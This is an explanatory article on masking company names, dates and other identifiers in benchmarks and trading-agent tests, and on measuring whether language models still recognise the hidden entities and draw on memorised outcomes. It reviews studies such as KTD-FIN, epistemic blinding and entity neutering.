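Two of the failures that Deußer and colleagues print look similar, but only one of the questions had become impossible.

The first question said that the euro traded at $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asked which of ten statements was true. The model correctly answered that the euro had appreciated. The masked version replaced the prices with "MONETARYVALUE-1" and "MONETARYVALUE-2", which showed that the prices differed but not which was higher.

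The mask removed the order of the prices, which the model needed to tell whether the euro had risen or fallen. The model assumed, correctly but with no basis in the masked text, that a euro now cost more dollars. It then contradicted that assumption by concluding that the euro had depreciated. A better mask would have kept the order, for example by doubling the prices to $2.72 and $2.80.

Hiding dates can also remove a relationship the model needs. If a contract requires 30 days' notice, a reader who sees only "date 1" and "date 2" cannot tell whether enough notice was given. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, leaves dates unmasked by default because they carry meaning in contracts.

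The other question asked what happens in a solar eclipse. The tool replaced "Earth" with "LOC-1" and "Sun" with "LOC-2" but left "Moon" visible. The options became:

- A: the Moon blocks LOC-1 from LOC-2
- B: the first four planets are aligned
- C: LOC-1 blocks the Moon from LOC-2
- D: the shadow of LOC-1 falls on LOC-2

The model chose the right answer, A, in the original version but D in the masked version. Deußer and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding key names can make the right answer impossible to identify.

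But a careful solver could still have found the answer. A solar eclipse involves the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, so the two hidden objects must be the Sun and the Earth. Option A says that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun if LOC-1 is the Earth, or the Sun from the Earth if LOC-1 is the Sun, and both describe a solar eclipse. Option D is wrong either way, because the Earth's shadow does not fall on the Sun and the Sun does not cast a shadow on the Earth.

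The mask made the question harder, because the label "LOC" does not distinguish a star from a planet. Labels such as "star 1" and "planet 1" would have kept that distinction, but here they would almost have revealed the names.

To check other masked questions with the same reasoning, a tester lists every way of filling in the labels that fits the visible text, then works out the right option for each. If the right option is always the same, the question still has an answer. The eclipse question passes this check, but the euro question fails because one order of prices means a rise and the other a fall.

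If a question fails, the tester can restore the detail it depends on. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) describes a similar system, which replaces private details selectively instead of all at once. Selective replacement is harder in a matching test, because the detail a solver needs may also give away the answer.

### When the text states the relationships

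The physics question with the scoring problem is a good example of harmless masking. It was about a space probe on Mars, and masking replaced the planets' names, so that gravity on LOC-1 was about 62% less than on LOC-2. A solver can conclude that the probe weighs less on LOC-1 but has the same mass without knowing that these are Mars and Earth.

School word problems often have this property. Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, replaced the numbers in a set of short arithmetic problems with letters. In one problem, Adam had 5 apples and ate 2 for breakfast, and the question was how many he would have left if he ate 1 more. With letters, he had w apples, ate x and then ate y more, so the answer was w − x − y.

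The words "had", "ate" and "more" are enough to show which operations to use. The solver does not need to know the numbers' values, because the answer is an expression rather than a number. Gaur and Saunshi accepted an answer if it gave the same result as the correct expression for each of 20 random sets of numbers.

A version of GPT-3, an early large language model, attempted 150 problems. Reasoning step by step, it got 68.9% right when the problems used numbers and 64.2% when they used letters. The standard error of each score is almost 4 points, so the difference is little evidence of a real loss.

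The choice of symbols affected the score, which was 64.4% with p, q, r and s but 58.4% with i, j, k and l. The model often misread symbols such as x1 and x2, and seemed to treat the digit as a multiplier. Testers who use indexed symbols such as "N1" for numbers should check whether their model makes the same mistake.

Masking numbers in this way also changes the skill being tested, because the model no longer has to do the arithmetic. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests arithmetic separately from working out which calculation to do. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model could be asked for her pay, $10, or only for the calculation, 12 × (50/60). In the symbolic version, she earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, so the answer is x × (y/60).

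On GSM8K, a set of problems that take two to eight steps, models that answered without written reasoning were better at setting up the calculation than at carrying it out. Written reasoning raised the average score of four models by 62.8 points on the original problems but only 6.7 on the symbolic ones, so it helped mostly with arithmetic. Masking numbers may therefore raise or lower a model's score even if it removes no shortcut.

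Without written reasoning, however, Llama 3 8B set up only 45.7% of the symbolic problems correctly, and Qwen2.5 32B set up 76.8%. Replacing x, y and z with random letters lowered Llama's score to 41.0%. The wording also has to keep the units, because if a mask hid "hour" and "minutes" in Weng's problem, a solver would not know to divide by 60.

Some researchers have used symbols to train models as well as test them. *AbstRaL* (2025) describes a method that replaces a problem's numbers with symbols such as "in0" and "in1", teaches the model to solve the problem in that form, and then puts the numbers back to calculate the answer.

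### Long stories and legal cases

Newer models seem to cope well with masks that keep individuals distinguishable. *STAGE* (2026) tests models on 151 film screenplays and includes a second version of each with every character renamed. Each character has a unique new name and keeps it throughout, and the scenes stay in the same order. The models answered 5,010 questions about each version, using scenes that a search program retrieved.

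| Model | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.8% | 61.4% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, although the GPT-5.5 results are consistent with a loss of up to 2.75 points. Removing the scenes lowered accuracy by 42 to 52 points, so most of the right answers depended on the text. Like the word problems, the screenplays contain most of the relationships that the questions are about. The models did not need a character's real name to work out what that character knew or wanted.

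For some tasks, a model does not need to tell people apart. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three small language models to predict whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, then tested them on masked documents. The documents contained 86 private details on average. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on the original text, and between 0.82 and 0.85 when the researchers replaced every detail with "XXXX". The models could presumably judge a case from what had happened to the people in it, without distinguishing one "XXXX" from another.

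The same mask could do more harm in a task such as diagnosis, where a patient's age is often important. In a medical example from the same paper, "a 54-year-old female" becomes "a XXXX female". A category label doesn't show that the missing detail is her age either, because the tool classes it as a date. The researchers' medical task was to identify the purpose of a doctor's remark, for which a patient's age is rarely important.

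## How is masking kept consistent across tables, tools and long tasks?

A GAMETime question fits into one prompt, so a tester only has to mask its names once. Masking gets harder when the same person or company appears in several tables, in replies from a search tool, or in months of news. If Dray is "Player A1" in a table of fouls but "Player A4" in the account of the game, a model cannot tell that they are the same player. If one table still says "Dray", it may reveal who Player A1 is everywhere else.

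### One set of codes for every table

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a six-step procedure for tasks in which a language model ranks the rows of a table, such as genes that might make good drug targets.

1. **Choose the columns to mask.** These contain identifiers that a model may know from training, such as gene names or tickers, the short codes that stand for companies on a stock exchange. Column headings, units and measurements stay.
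2. **Build one code map.** A program collects every name from all the tables, shuffles the names and gives each one a code, such as Gene_088. A gene has the same code wherever it appears.
3. **Treat features that betray identity.** A company's market value and industry together identify most of the largest American companies. The analyst can rescale such columns, sort their values into bins or drop them.
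4. **Shuffle the rows.** Otherwise a row's position might be a clue, for example if the table was in alphabetical order.
5. **Compare masked and unmasked runs.** The same model ranks both versions in separate sessions, and the analyst looks at how the rankings differ.
6. **Map the codes back.** The program turns the codes in the model's answer into real names.

Cuccarese does not claim that masked rankings are better. If a model knows that drugs against a gene already exist, that may be a good reason to rank the gene highly. But a researcher who asked for a ranking based only on the table needs to know whether the model used anything else.

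In the main test, Claude received 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers and chose the best 20 from seven measurements, such as how often each gene was mutated. For colorectal cancer, it ranked the well-known gene KRAS first when it could see the name and fifth when it could not. In the named version it justified the choice by mentioning existing drugs, which were not in the table. Cuccarese gives five other examples of large shifts:

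| Gene | Cancer | Rank with name shown | Rank with name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS | Colorectal | 1 | 5 |
| PTEN | Glioblastoma (brain) | 3 | 15 |
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 6 | 20 |
| DPP8 | Glioblastoma (brain) | 9 | 3 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 11 | 2 |
| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 17 | 6 |

On average, the masked and unmasked top 20s shared 84% of their genes, ranging from 75% for glioblastoma to 90% for colorectal cancer and a type of leukaemia. Both versions included all 11 genes that approved drugs already target.

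Names made more difference in a second test, where Claude picked the 20 best-value shares from about 500 large American companies. Over five runs with different random seeds, the masked and unmasked lists shared an average of 13 of the 20 companies.

This small study by one author used one model and ran each cancer only once per condition. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the lists might have differed somewhat even without masking. The overlap stayed at 12 to 14 companies across the five share-picking runs, but this doesn't show how much two unmasked lists would overlap. *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) included a check of this kind in its tests of biology questions. Some questions named no gene or drug, so the masked and unmasked prompts were identical, and the model scored 81.8% on both.

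Cuccarese's evidence that the share rankings shifted systematically is also weak. The health insurers Elevance and Cigna rose in four of the five runs when the model saw their tickers. But a share that moved up or down at random would have about a 19% chance of rising in at least four of five runs, so a few of the shares near the top would probably rise that often by chance.

The masked run may not have hidden KRAS from Claude. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies the gene, but the table kept this figure, and Claude cited it. In one masked explanation, Claude also mentioned mutations in the gene's "GTPase domain", which is not among the seven measurements. Claude had probably recognised KRAS, unless the prompt contained more than the paper lists. If so, Claude's knowledge of the gene mattered more than the move from first to fifth suggests.

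### Turning codes back into names

The last step can fail if a model alters a code or makes up a new one. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured such failures in a privacy tool that masks personal details before a document goes to an outside model, then restores them in the reply. Two small models wrote summaries and letters from masked documents, giving 760 replies in each language.

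The tool restored at least 99% of its placeholders in UK English, but only 94.6% of the names in Russian. Russian surnames change endings depending on their role in a sentence, and the tool often produced the wrong form. An earlier version also failed to restore placeholders when a model dropped one of the brackets around them.

None of this affects GAMETime, where the answer is a single letter. In a ranking task, the tester can ask for a plain list of codes and separately report any codes that are not in the map. Otherwise, a formatting error could look like a loss of reasoning ability, which is one possible explanation for the large fall that Deußer and colleagues found on RGB.

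### Aliases in an agent's tools

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps and can call tools, such as a program that looks up prices. Each tool could reveal a real name that the test is meant to hide.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, dealt with this in KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which agents trade the shares of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The agents receive prices and trading volumes but no news or company accounts. There are four levels of masking, shown here for the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai with an invented alias:

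| Level | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | SH600519 | 1 April 2024 |
| Stocks hidden | asset_0042 | 1 April 2024 |
| Dates hidden | SH600519 | day_+0 |
| Both hidden | asset_0042 | day_+0 |

The two middle levels help separate a model's knowledge of a company from its knowledge of a period. A date can affect a model's answers even without a company name. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for market forecasts. Adding only the date made forecasts for crisis months, such as those in late 2008, gloomier relative to forecasts for calm years. The effect was statistically significant in all six of the 2026 models tested.

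KTD-FIN keeps the alias map in the harness, the program that runs the agent and connects it to its tools. If an agent asks for the recent prices of asset_0042, the harness changes the alias to SH600519 and any relative day to a real date, then sends the request to the database. It replaces the real ticker and dates in the reply with the alias and relative days before the agent sees them. If the agent then orders 100 shares of asset_0042, the harness translates the alias again so that the market simulator can carry out the order.

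The database would find no company called asset_0042, so the query has to use the real name. The reply then has to be masked again, because a single unmasked reply could reveal the company for the rest of the run.

Each alias stays the same throughout a run so that the agent can recognise the shares it already owns. The harness reshuffles the aliases between runs. It calculates returns, volatility and other measures from the original prices, so masking does not change the evidence the agent should use to trade.

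Gaps in relative day numbers can reveal the weekends. A sample run in the paper began on Monday 1 April 2024, and the latest prices available on day 0 are from day −3. An agent could also notice a long holiday such as Chinese New Year, which would narrow down the time of year. Numbering only the trading days would hide these gaps, though an agent might have a legitimate use for them.

Web search would be harder to mask, because a page may describe events after the date on which the agent is supposed to be acting. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a system that filters search results by date and then checks for remaining leaks. An audit still found leakage of 1.37% in what the system returned.

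### What the agents did without names

Zhu and colleagues tested one model, Step-3.5-Flash, with three amounts of information. The table gives its median return over test periods of about 43 trading days.

| Information available | Nothing hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A prepared table of price data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Six tools for looking up data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

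When the model received only identifiers, it traded if they were real and held cash if they were masked. Its trades with real identifiers must have relied on what it had learned about the companies in training. The masked result is less informative, because a list of codes gives no reason to prefer one share to another, and the prompt allowed the model not to trade.

Zhu and colleagues report a stronger result in their introduction, saying that a model refused to trade in all 25 masked runs even though it had the same price figures as before. This does not fit the table, since a model that lost 3.76% with masked price data must have traded. The 25 refusals probably came from the runs with identifiers only.

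Masking also changed the reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave for its trades. When it saw real tickers, it called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power a "defensive utility", although the data mentioned neither industry. With both names and dates hidden, it referred only to factors such as recent returns and volatility.

The model still described industries when only the dates were hidden, but not when only the stocks were hidden. The tickers therefore seem to have prompted more outside knowledge than the dates did. Masking evidently did not stop the model from making things up, since it described one masked company's "fundamental support" as strong without any information about its business.

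Zhu and colleagues print only 14 of these explanations and do not count how often each kind occurred. One mentions a sharp rise on 18 October, which they treat as a memory. But the real dates were visible in that run, and one tool returns daily prices, so the model may have read the rise from the data.

When the model could use tools, hiding names and dates changed its median return by only 0.28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models, which all did slightly worse with masking. GPT-5.5 went from −0.15% to −1.43%, Doubao-Seed-2.0 from −2.97% to −4.07%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from −0.40% to −1.44%. These differences are small compared with the market's own moves, which ranged from −6.5% to +24.3% in the test periods, and the paper gives no margins of error.

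Masking can change a model's behaviour a lot even when its returns stay similar. With masking, Claude Opus 4.7 traded more than three times as much, and the share of days on which it placed no orders fell from 20% to 2%.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found a gap of about the same size in American shares. In 43 pairs of runs, agents earned 1.3 points more on average when they saw real names and dates. They did so mostly by holding more of the market, which made their portfolios rise and fall more closely with it, rather than by picking better shares.

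### Could models see through the aliases?

Zhu and colleagues tested the masking separately by giving ten models the same masked data that an agent would see. Each model tried to name the company and the date for 200 snapshots, each covering one share on one day. The table shows how often the models succeeded, counting a date as correct if it was within 7, 30 or 90 days of the true date.

| Model | Company, first guess | Company, five guesses | Date within 7 days | Within 30 | Within 90 | Company (five guesses) and date (7 days) |
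|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 10.2% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.2% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 11.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 1.5% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
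| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% | 34.0% | 0.5% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| Random guessing | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

Each model named the company on its first guess at most 3.0% of the time, and within five guesses at most 10.2%. At most 1.5% of attempts got both the company and the date right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remaining leakage is negligible.

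The masked data still showed a share's board, the section of the stock market on which it is listed, because agents need it to follow the rules on daily price limits. The models named the board correctly at least 99.5% of the time, which may help explain why 10.2% is well above the 1.4% expected from random guessing.

Knowing which of the four boards a share is on makes a random guess about four times as likely to be right. Suppose a board contains n of the N companies and supplies n/N of the questions. A random guess within that board is right 1/n of the time, so the board adds 1/N to the overall success rate. The four boards together give 4/N, compared with 1/N for a guesser who ignores them. If every board supplied the same number of questions, the rate would be at least as high. Five guesses would therefore succeed about 5.6% of the time without recognizing the company. Several models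 were close to that figure, and the best exceeded it by less than five percentage points, so the aliases hid the companies fairly well.

They hid the dates less well. GLM-5.1 guessed the date to within seven days for 16.0% of snapshots and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14.7%, about eight times the rate for random guessing. This weakness doesn't show in the success rate for identifying company and date together, and an agent may not need to identify the company to profit. The CSI 300 rose by 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, so an agent that recognised the date as early September could have made money by buying almost any stock.

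There is no sign that the models profited in this way. In the benchmark's main test, which ran from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden, GLM-5.1 lost 3.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 8.3%, while the index gained 36.9%. However, agents in that test had a clue beyond the snapshots, because their prompts also gave the index's total return since the start of the run.

### Matching the news to the table

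News makes consistency harder because a headline can identify a company without naming it. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, tried to prevent this in BlindTrade, a system for trading shares in large American companies. They replaced "AAPL", Apple's ticker, with "STOCK_0026", and used a Google database of people, companies and products to find related names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook", which a list of companies would miss.

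In BlindTrade, language models score each share and a second program combines the scores into predictions. To check for leakage, Jeon and Lee shuffled these predictions among the shares. The absolute rank correlation between predictions and later returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004.

This suggests that the predictions contained a little information about returns, but it doesn't show where that information came from. If a model had recognised Apple and remembered how its shares performed, shuffling would have destroyed that information too. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that some leakage may remain and that they never compared masked with unmasked inputs.

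Numbers in the news also have to agree with the table. Wang's benchmark uses the same alias for a company in its headlines and its price data, and rescales every share price to start at 100. It rescales per-share amounts in the headlines by the same factor. Suppose a share starts at $250 and an analyst predicts that it will reach $300. After rescaling, the price is 100 and the prediction is 120, still a rise of 20%. If only the table were rescaled, the analyst would seem to expect the price to triple.

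In a matching test, the tester would still need to remove rescaled prices from the text, because a model can match them as easily as real ones.

### Masking a story that lasts for months

Each timeline in *SocietyBench* contains 39 to 168 dated entries about a single event, such as a tariff dispute. Each has one table of replacement names and one random date shift of up to 180 days in either direction. Every date in a timeline moves by the same amount, so the gaps between entries stay the same. The Chinese and English versions use the same replacements and dates, so a reader cannot use one version to decode the other.

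After the replacements, three language models try to identify the event. If they find clues, the program adds replacements or picks a new date shift and tries again, up to five times. An event that a model can still name does not go into the benchmark. A final pass compares the masked timeline with the original and repairs passages that no longer make sense.

Shifting dates can create contradictions. Moving a timeline by 100 days turns a Friday into a Sunday, which would be odd for a report about share trading. Shifting by whole weeks would avoid this, but a shift of nearly six months would still move a January snowstorm to July.

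In a long task, a leak may also last only a day, and a spot check may miss it. Wang shows how this can happen with a related fault, in which agents see information from the future. Wang planted four kinds of leak in recorded runs and tested whether an automatic check would find them.

The check covered three fixed days in each run, but the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day. In the 2026 runs, none of the three days was a decision day, and the check missed every leak that lasted a single day. When Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks. A tester could try this with masking by planting a real ticker in one tool reply and seeing whether the scan for leftover names finds it.

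## Can a model still work out who and when the text is about?

Even when its name is hidden, a model may recognise a company it knows from a description that fits no other company. A scan for leftover names, which can find a stray ticker, would miss such a description. Testers therefore ask models to guess the hidden details and record how often they succeed.

### What identifies a masked text

Sometimes one fact is enough to identify the person in a masked text. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), a study of whether language models can name the people in masked documents, includes a biography of Abraham Lincoln that masks his name but still describes him as the 16th president of the United States, assassinated in 1865. It also includes a line from a masked Swiss court ruling, which reveals only that someone brought a complaint against the debt enforcement office of the Sense district. A model could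 name that person only if it already knew the case.

Company news usually falls in between. Dehkordi and colleagues say that a drug approval, a store count or an earnings forecast range can point to a single company.

A combination of details can also identify a company, even if many companies share each detail. Suppose a test covers 500 companies, and a masked report describes a retailer (one company in 20) that has raised its forecast (one in 5) and is closing its shops in Canada (one in 50). If these facts are independent, the expected number of other companies that fit all three is about 500/(20 × 5 × 50), or 0.1. Fewer details are needed if they are precise figures. Revenue to the nearest million dollars and earnings per share to the cent would together usually fit only one company in one quarter.

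Wording is another clue. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave several models 125 words from an unpublished draft and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Piper noted that much of her writing is public and that the passage was clearly the start of a political column, which left few likely authors. This is one anecdote, but it shows why replacing names may not be enough if the surrounding wording stays the same.

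### Measuring recognition

The simplest test is to ask a model an open-ended question. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) used earnings calls from 35 information companies and prompted a model to reply with only the company's ticker.

The tester then has to decide which answers are close enough. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the similarity between the guessed name and the real one from 0 to 100, and accepted scores of 75 or more. This rule allows small spelling mistakes, but it can also reject correct answers. "Apple" and "Apple Inc." score only about 70, so a tester should remove endings such as "Inc." before comparing names.

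An obvious baseline for open guessing is one divided by the number of companies. This is often too low, because some companies appear in more texts than others and models may favour famous names. A better baseline takes the model's habits into account. If company c is the subject of a share p of the texts, and the model names it in a share g of its guesses, then a model that ignored the texts would be right this often:

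baseline = sum of p × g over all companies

Suppose 10% of the texts are about Apple and the model answers "Apple" 40% of the time, regardless of the text. Those answers alone would be correct for 4% of all texts. If the tester looked only at the texts about Apple, the model would seem to recognise 40% of them.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues reduced each headline to a sentence about its likely effect on the company, then masked that sentence. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that the firm could gain revenue from new consumers in "location_x". From such sentences, GPT-4o named the right company for 46.3% of Apple's headlines but only 0.6% of Nvidia's. Apple's news may be more distinctive, but GPT-4o may also have usually answered "Apple" when it could not identify the company. In a wider sample of very large companies, GPT-4o was right 6.2% of the time, slightly less often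 than if it had always named the company with the most headlines.

A tester can ask for a ranked list of guesses to detect partial recognition, where a model narrows the answer down to a few companies. With five guesses among N equally common companies, the chance baseline is 5/N. The tester can also ask how sure the model is. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) includes a prompt for three guesses at each personal detail of an online commenter, and a certainty rating from 1 to 5. If most of the correct guesses come with high ratings, the tester can remove those texts and keep the rest.

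For dates, the tester usually accepts any answer within a window around the true date. The baseline depends on how long the window and the period are. A window of seven days either side covers 15 days, so a date picked at random from a 14-month period would be right about 3.5% of the time. The baseline is higher for earnings calls, because many companies hold them in the same few weeks of each quarter.

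Finally, the tester can offer a short list of candidates and ask which one fits the text. This is easier than an open question because the model doesn't have to produce the name itself. It is also closer to a text-to-data matching test, where the model only has to pick the best of four options. With four candidates, the baseline is again 25%, as long as nothing except the text favours the right one.

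### Masking until the guesses fail

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) made guessing part of the masking process, in a method they call entity neutering. One language model hides the identifying details and another tries to recover them. Wu and colleagues used a version with four steps:

1. **Mask.** A model replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders.
2. **Guess.** A second model tries to name the company and the date. If it gets both wrong, the text is finished.
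3. **Paraphrase.** If it gets either one right, a model rewrites the text to remove recognisable phrases. For example, "Speaking first today" becomes "We will begin today with remarks from".
4. **Guess again.** If the second model still identifies the company or the date, the process returns to step 1 with instructions to mask more heavily.

The process runs for at most three rounds. After that, Wu and colleagues keep the last version, even if the second model can still identify it.

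Engelberg and colleagues tested entity neutering on more than 500,000 financial news articles. They report that, after neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. They also had a model judge whether each article was good or bad news for the company. Among the articles that the models could not identify, the judgements of the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time.

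The stopping rule makes a low identification rate easier to achieve, because the process ends as soon as the second model fails. Suppose a model could name the company from a text in half of its attempts, and paraphrasing made no difference. Three rounds allow six guesses. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1/2)⁶, about 98%, so the text would almost certainly pass without becoming any more anonymous. A fairer check would use several new guesses, preferably from a stronger model that took no part in the masking.

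Wu and colleagues compared neutering with standard entity recognition on earnings calls. The standard method uses a small program to replace names, places, dates and amounts with indexed labels such as "ORG_1". GPT-4o-mini then tried to identify the masked calls.

| | Entity recognition | Entity neutering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text hidden | 18.92% | 11.51% |
| Company named correctly | 66.88% | 9.04% |
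| Date correct to within seven days | 6.03% | 2.81% |

Neutering protected the companies' identities much better, although it appears to have hidden less of the text. The shares of text hidden are only roughly comparable, because Wu and colleagues counted placeholders in the neutered version and original words in the standard program's version. But the amount hidden is a poor guide to anonymity. The standard program replaced even "today" and "annual" in an Apple call, which does little to hide Apple. It left the descriptions between the labels unchanged, while neutering could rewrite them.

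Even after neutering, GPT-4o-mini correctly named companies far more often than random guessing would. A random guess would almost never be right, because the calls came from companies in an index of about 3,000. This is consistent with Engelberg and colleagues' result for news articles, because a call contains many more clues than an article does. The calls averaged 9,539 tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes.

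A different model may also recognise more. GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o-mini, often recognised the earnings calls on which Lopez-Lira and colleagues say they used the neutering approach. But the masked Ethan Allen call they print still reads like an ordinary speech with tags in it, so they may have paraphrased less than Wu and colleagues did.

The low rates for dates are weaker evidence that the dates are well hidden than they seem. The main sample of calls runs from November 2023 to December 2024, a period in which random dates would be right about 3.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so it was unlikely to suggest dates in that period. A model with later training data might do much better on the same text.

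If GPT-4o-mini had never seen these calls, it must have recognised two-thirds of the companies from general knowledge of their businesses. GPT-4o probably did the same with some of the newer headlines.

### Choosing between four similar companies

Dehkordi and colleagues tested recognition with 400 masked descriptions of companies and their news from July to September 2025. For each description, a model had to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. The descriptions gave the sector and size, so a model could otherwise have ruled out many candidates without reading the news.

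In their first version, the researchers drew the three wrong companies at random. The right company always had news to describe, while a random company might have had little or none, so someone who knew only how much news each company had received could pick the right one 36% of the time. They corrected this flaw in the final version by choosing wrong companies with similar amounts of news. The same strategy then succeeded 28% of the time, and they used this figure as the baseline instead of 25%.

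All the models tested were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the share of companies each model recognised. It is calculated as (score − 28%)/(100% − 28%), which assumes that a model either recognises a company with certainty or does no better than the 28% baseline.

| Model | Right company chosen | Estimated share recognised |
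|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra (commercial) | 74% | 64% |
| Two other commercial models | 68% and 66% | 56% and 53% |
| mercury-decide (commercial) | 62% | 47% |
| Laya (open weights) | 32% | 6% |
| Matched baseline | 28% | 0% |

With 400 questions, the 95% interval for each score extends 4 to 5 points either way. Every commercial model was far above the baseline, but Laya's score could be due to chance.

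Dehkordi and colleagues decided in advance to reject any model that scored above 40%. All six commercial models that reached this stage exceeded that limit. The researchers kept three of them for comparison and recorded that decision before they looked at the final results.

The masking had left very few names in the text, so the models must have recognised most of the companies from the news itself.

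### Did recognition produce the forecasts?

The commercial models' forecasts had a small but clear correlation with overnight share price moves, from one day's close to the next day's opening (rank correlation 0.074 to 0.077). They had no correlation with price moves after the market opened. All the models were released after the period they were forecasting, and their developers have not disclosed the training data, so it could include information about the companies' later performance.

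Dehkordi and colleagues give three reasons to think that memory did not produce the overnight result. One is that Laya showed the same pattern, although it recognised hardly any companies. Its correlation was 0.037 overnight and slightly negative after the opening. This is good evidence that a model can get some of the result without recognising the company. But Laya's overnight correlation was only half that of the commercial models, and recognition could explain some of the difference.

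They also point out that showing d1-ultra the real names hardly improved its forecasts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because d1-ultra could already identify many of the companies. If a model can identify a masked report as being about Apple, restoring the name adds little information, so its forecasts might stay the same even if they relied on memory.

Dehkordi and colleagues also argue that d1-ultra would not have got worse over time if it had been trained on the 2026 outcomes. Its correlation with the whole day's price move fell from 0.097 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.039 in the first seven months of 2026. However, a model whose training data covered 2025 well and 2026 poorly would also have got worse. The best reply to this objection is that a model with a stated training cutoff of April 2024 declined too, from 0.052 to 0.001, and it could not have remembered either period.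 Something other than memory therefore probably caused at least part of the fall.

Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons directly tests memory. They have planned a test that does, using news published from 22 October 2026 onwards, after the release of every model, and will repeat the recognition task on this news. If the models still recognise the companies but their forecasts get worse compared with those of simpler programs, this would suggest that the models had remembered some of the earlier outcomes.

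### Recognising a company is only the first step

Recall can affect a model's answer only if the model identifies the company and the date, recalls what happened next, and uses that memory. If a model recognised 64% of companies, recalled the outcome for 10% of those, and used the memory half the time, recall would affect only about 3% of its answers. The 10% and the one-half are invented, but they show why a high recognition rate does not prove that recall inflated a score.

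To test the second step, a tester can name the company and ask about the outcome directly, as Gao and colleagues did with Kodak's share price. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* includes a similar question about company accounts, asking whether Amazon's capital expenditure rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020. For every item in a test, a tester could first ask the model to identify the masked company and date, then show it the real ones and ask for the outcome. Items where the model answers both questions correctly are most at risk.

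*Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) examined memory in agents that had to pick a winner between two companies. The masked material still revealed a lot about which companies they were, but measures of what a model remembered were only weakly and inconsistently related to its answers. The Qwen model remembered one company better than the other in 28 tasks, and that company was the right answer in 15 of them. For DeepSeek, the better-remembered company was the right answer in 9 of 20 tasks. Always choosing the better-remembered company would therefore have been about as accurate as guessing at random.

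Qwen and DeepSeek both made fewer tool calls when names were visible. Qwen averaged 27 per task, compared with 31 when names were hidden, and DeepSeek averaged 23 instead of 29. Qwen also answered more tasks correctly with names, 36 out of 48 compared with 31, but a gap this size could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek got 29 right with or without names.

A recall test would miss a model that relies on a company's reputation rather than recall. To detect that, the tester would need to compare the model's answers on masked and unmasked text, ideally for companies it cannot recognise when masked.

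### News and prices

Masked prices seem to reveal much less about a company's identity than masked news. When Zhu and colleagues tested masked share prices, the best models named the company on their first guess only 3.0% of the time. The question was open-ended, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 62% to 74% for news. But a model that recognised 3% of companies and guessed the rest at random would score only about 27% with four candidates. It might score somewhat higher if it could also rule out some candidates.

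The difference makes sense because a news report describes what a company sells, where it operates and what has just happened to it, while a few weeks of price changes could belong to many companies unless the model has memorized the exact numbers. Dates are harder to hide in price data because most shares react to the same large market movements.

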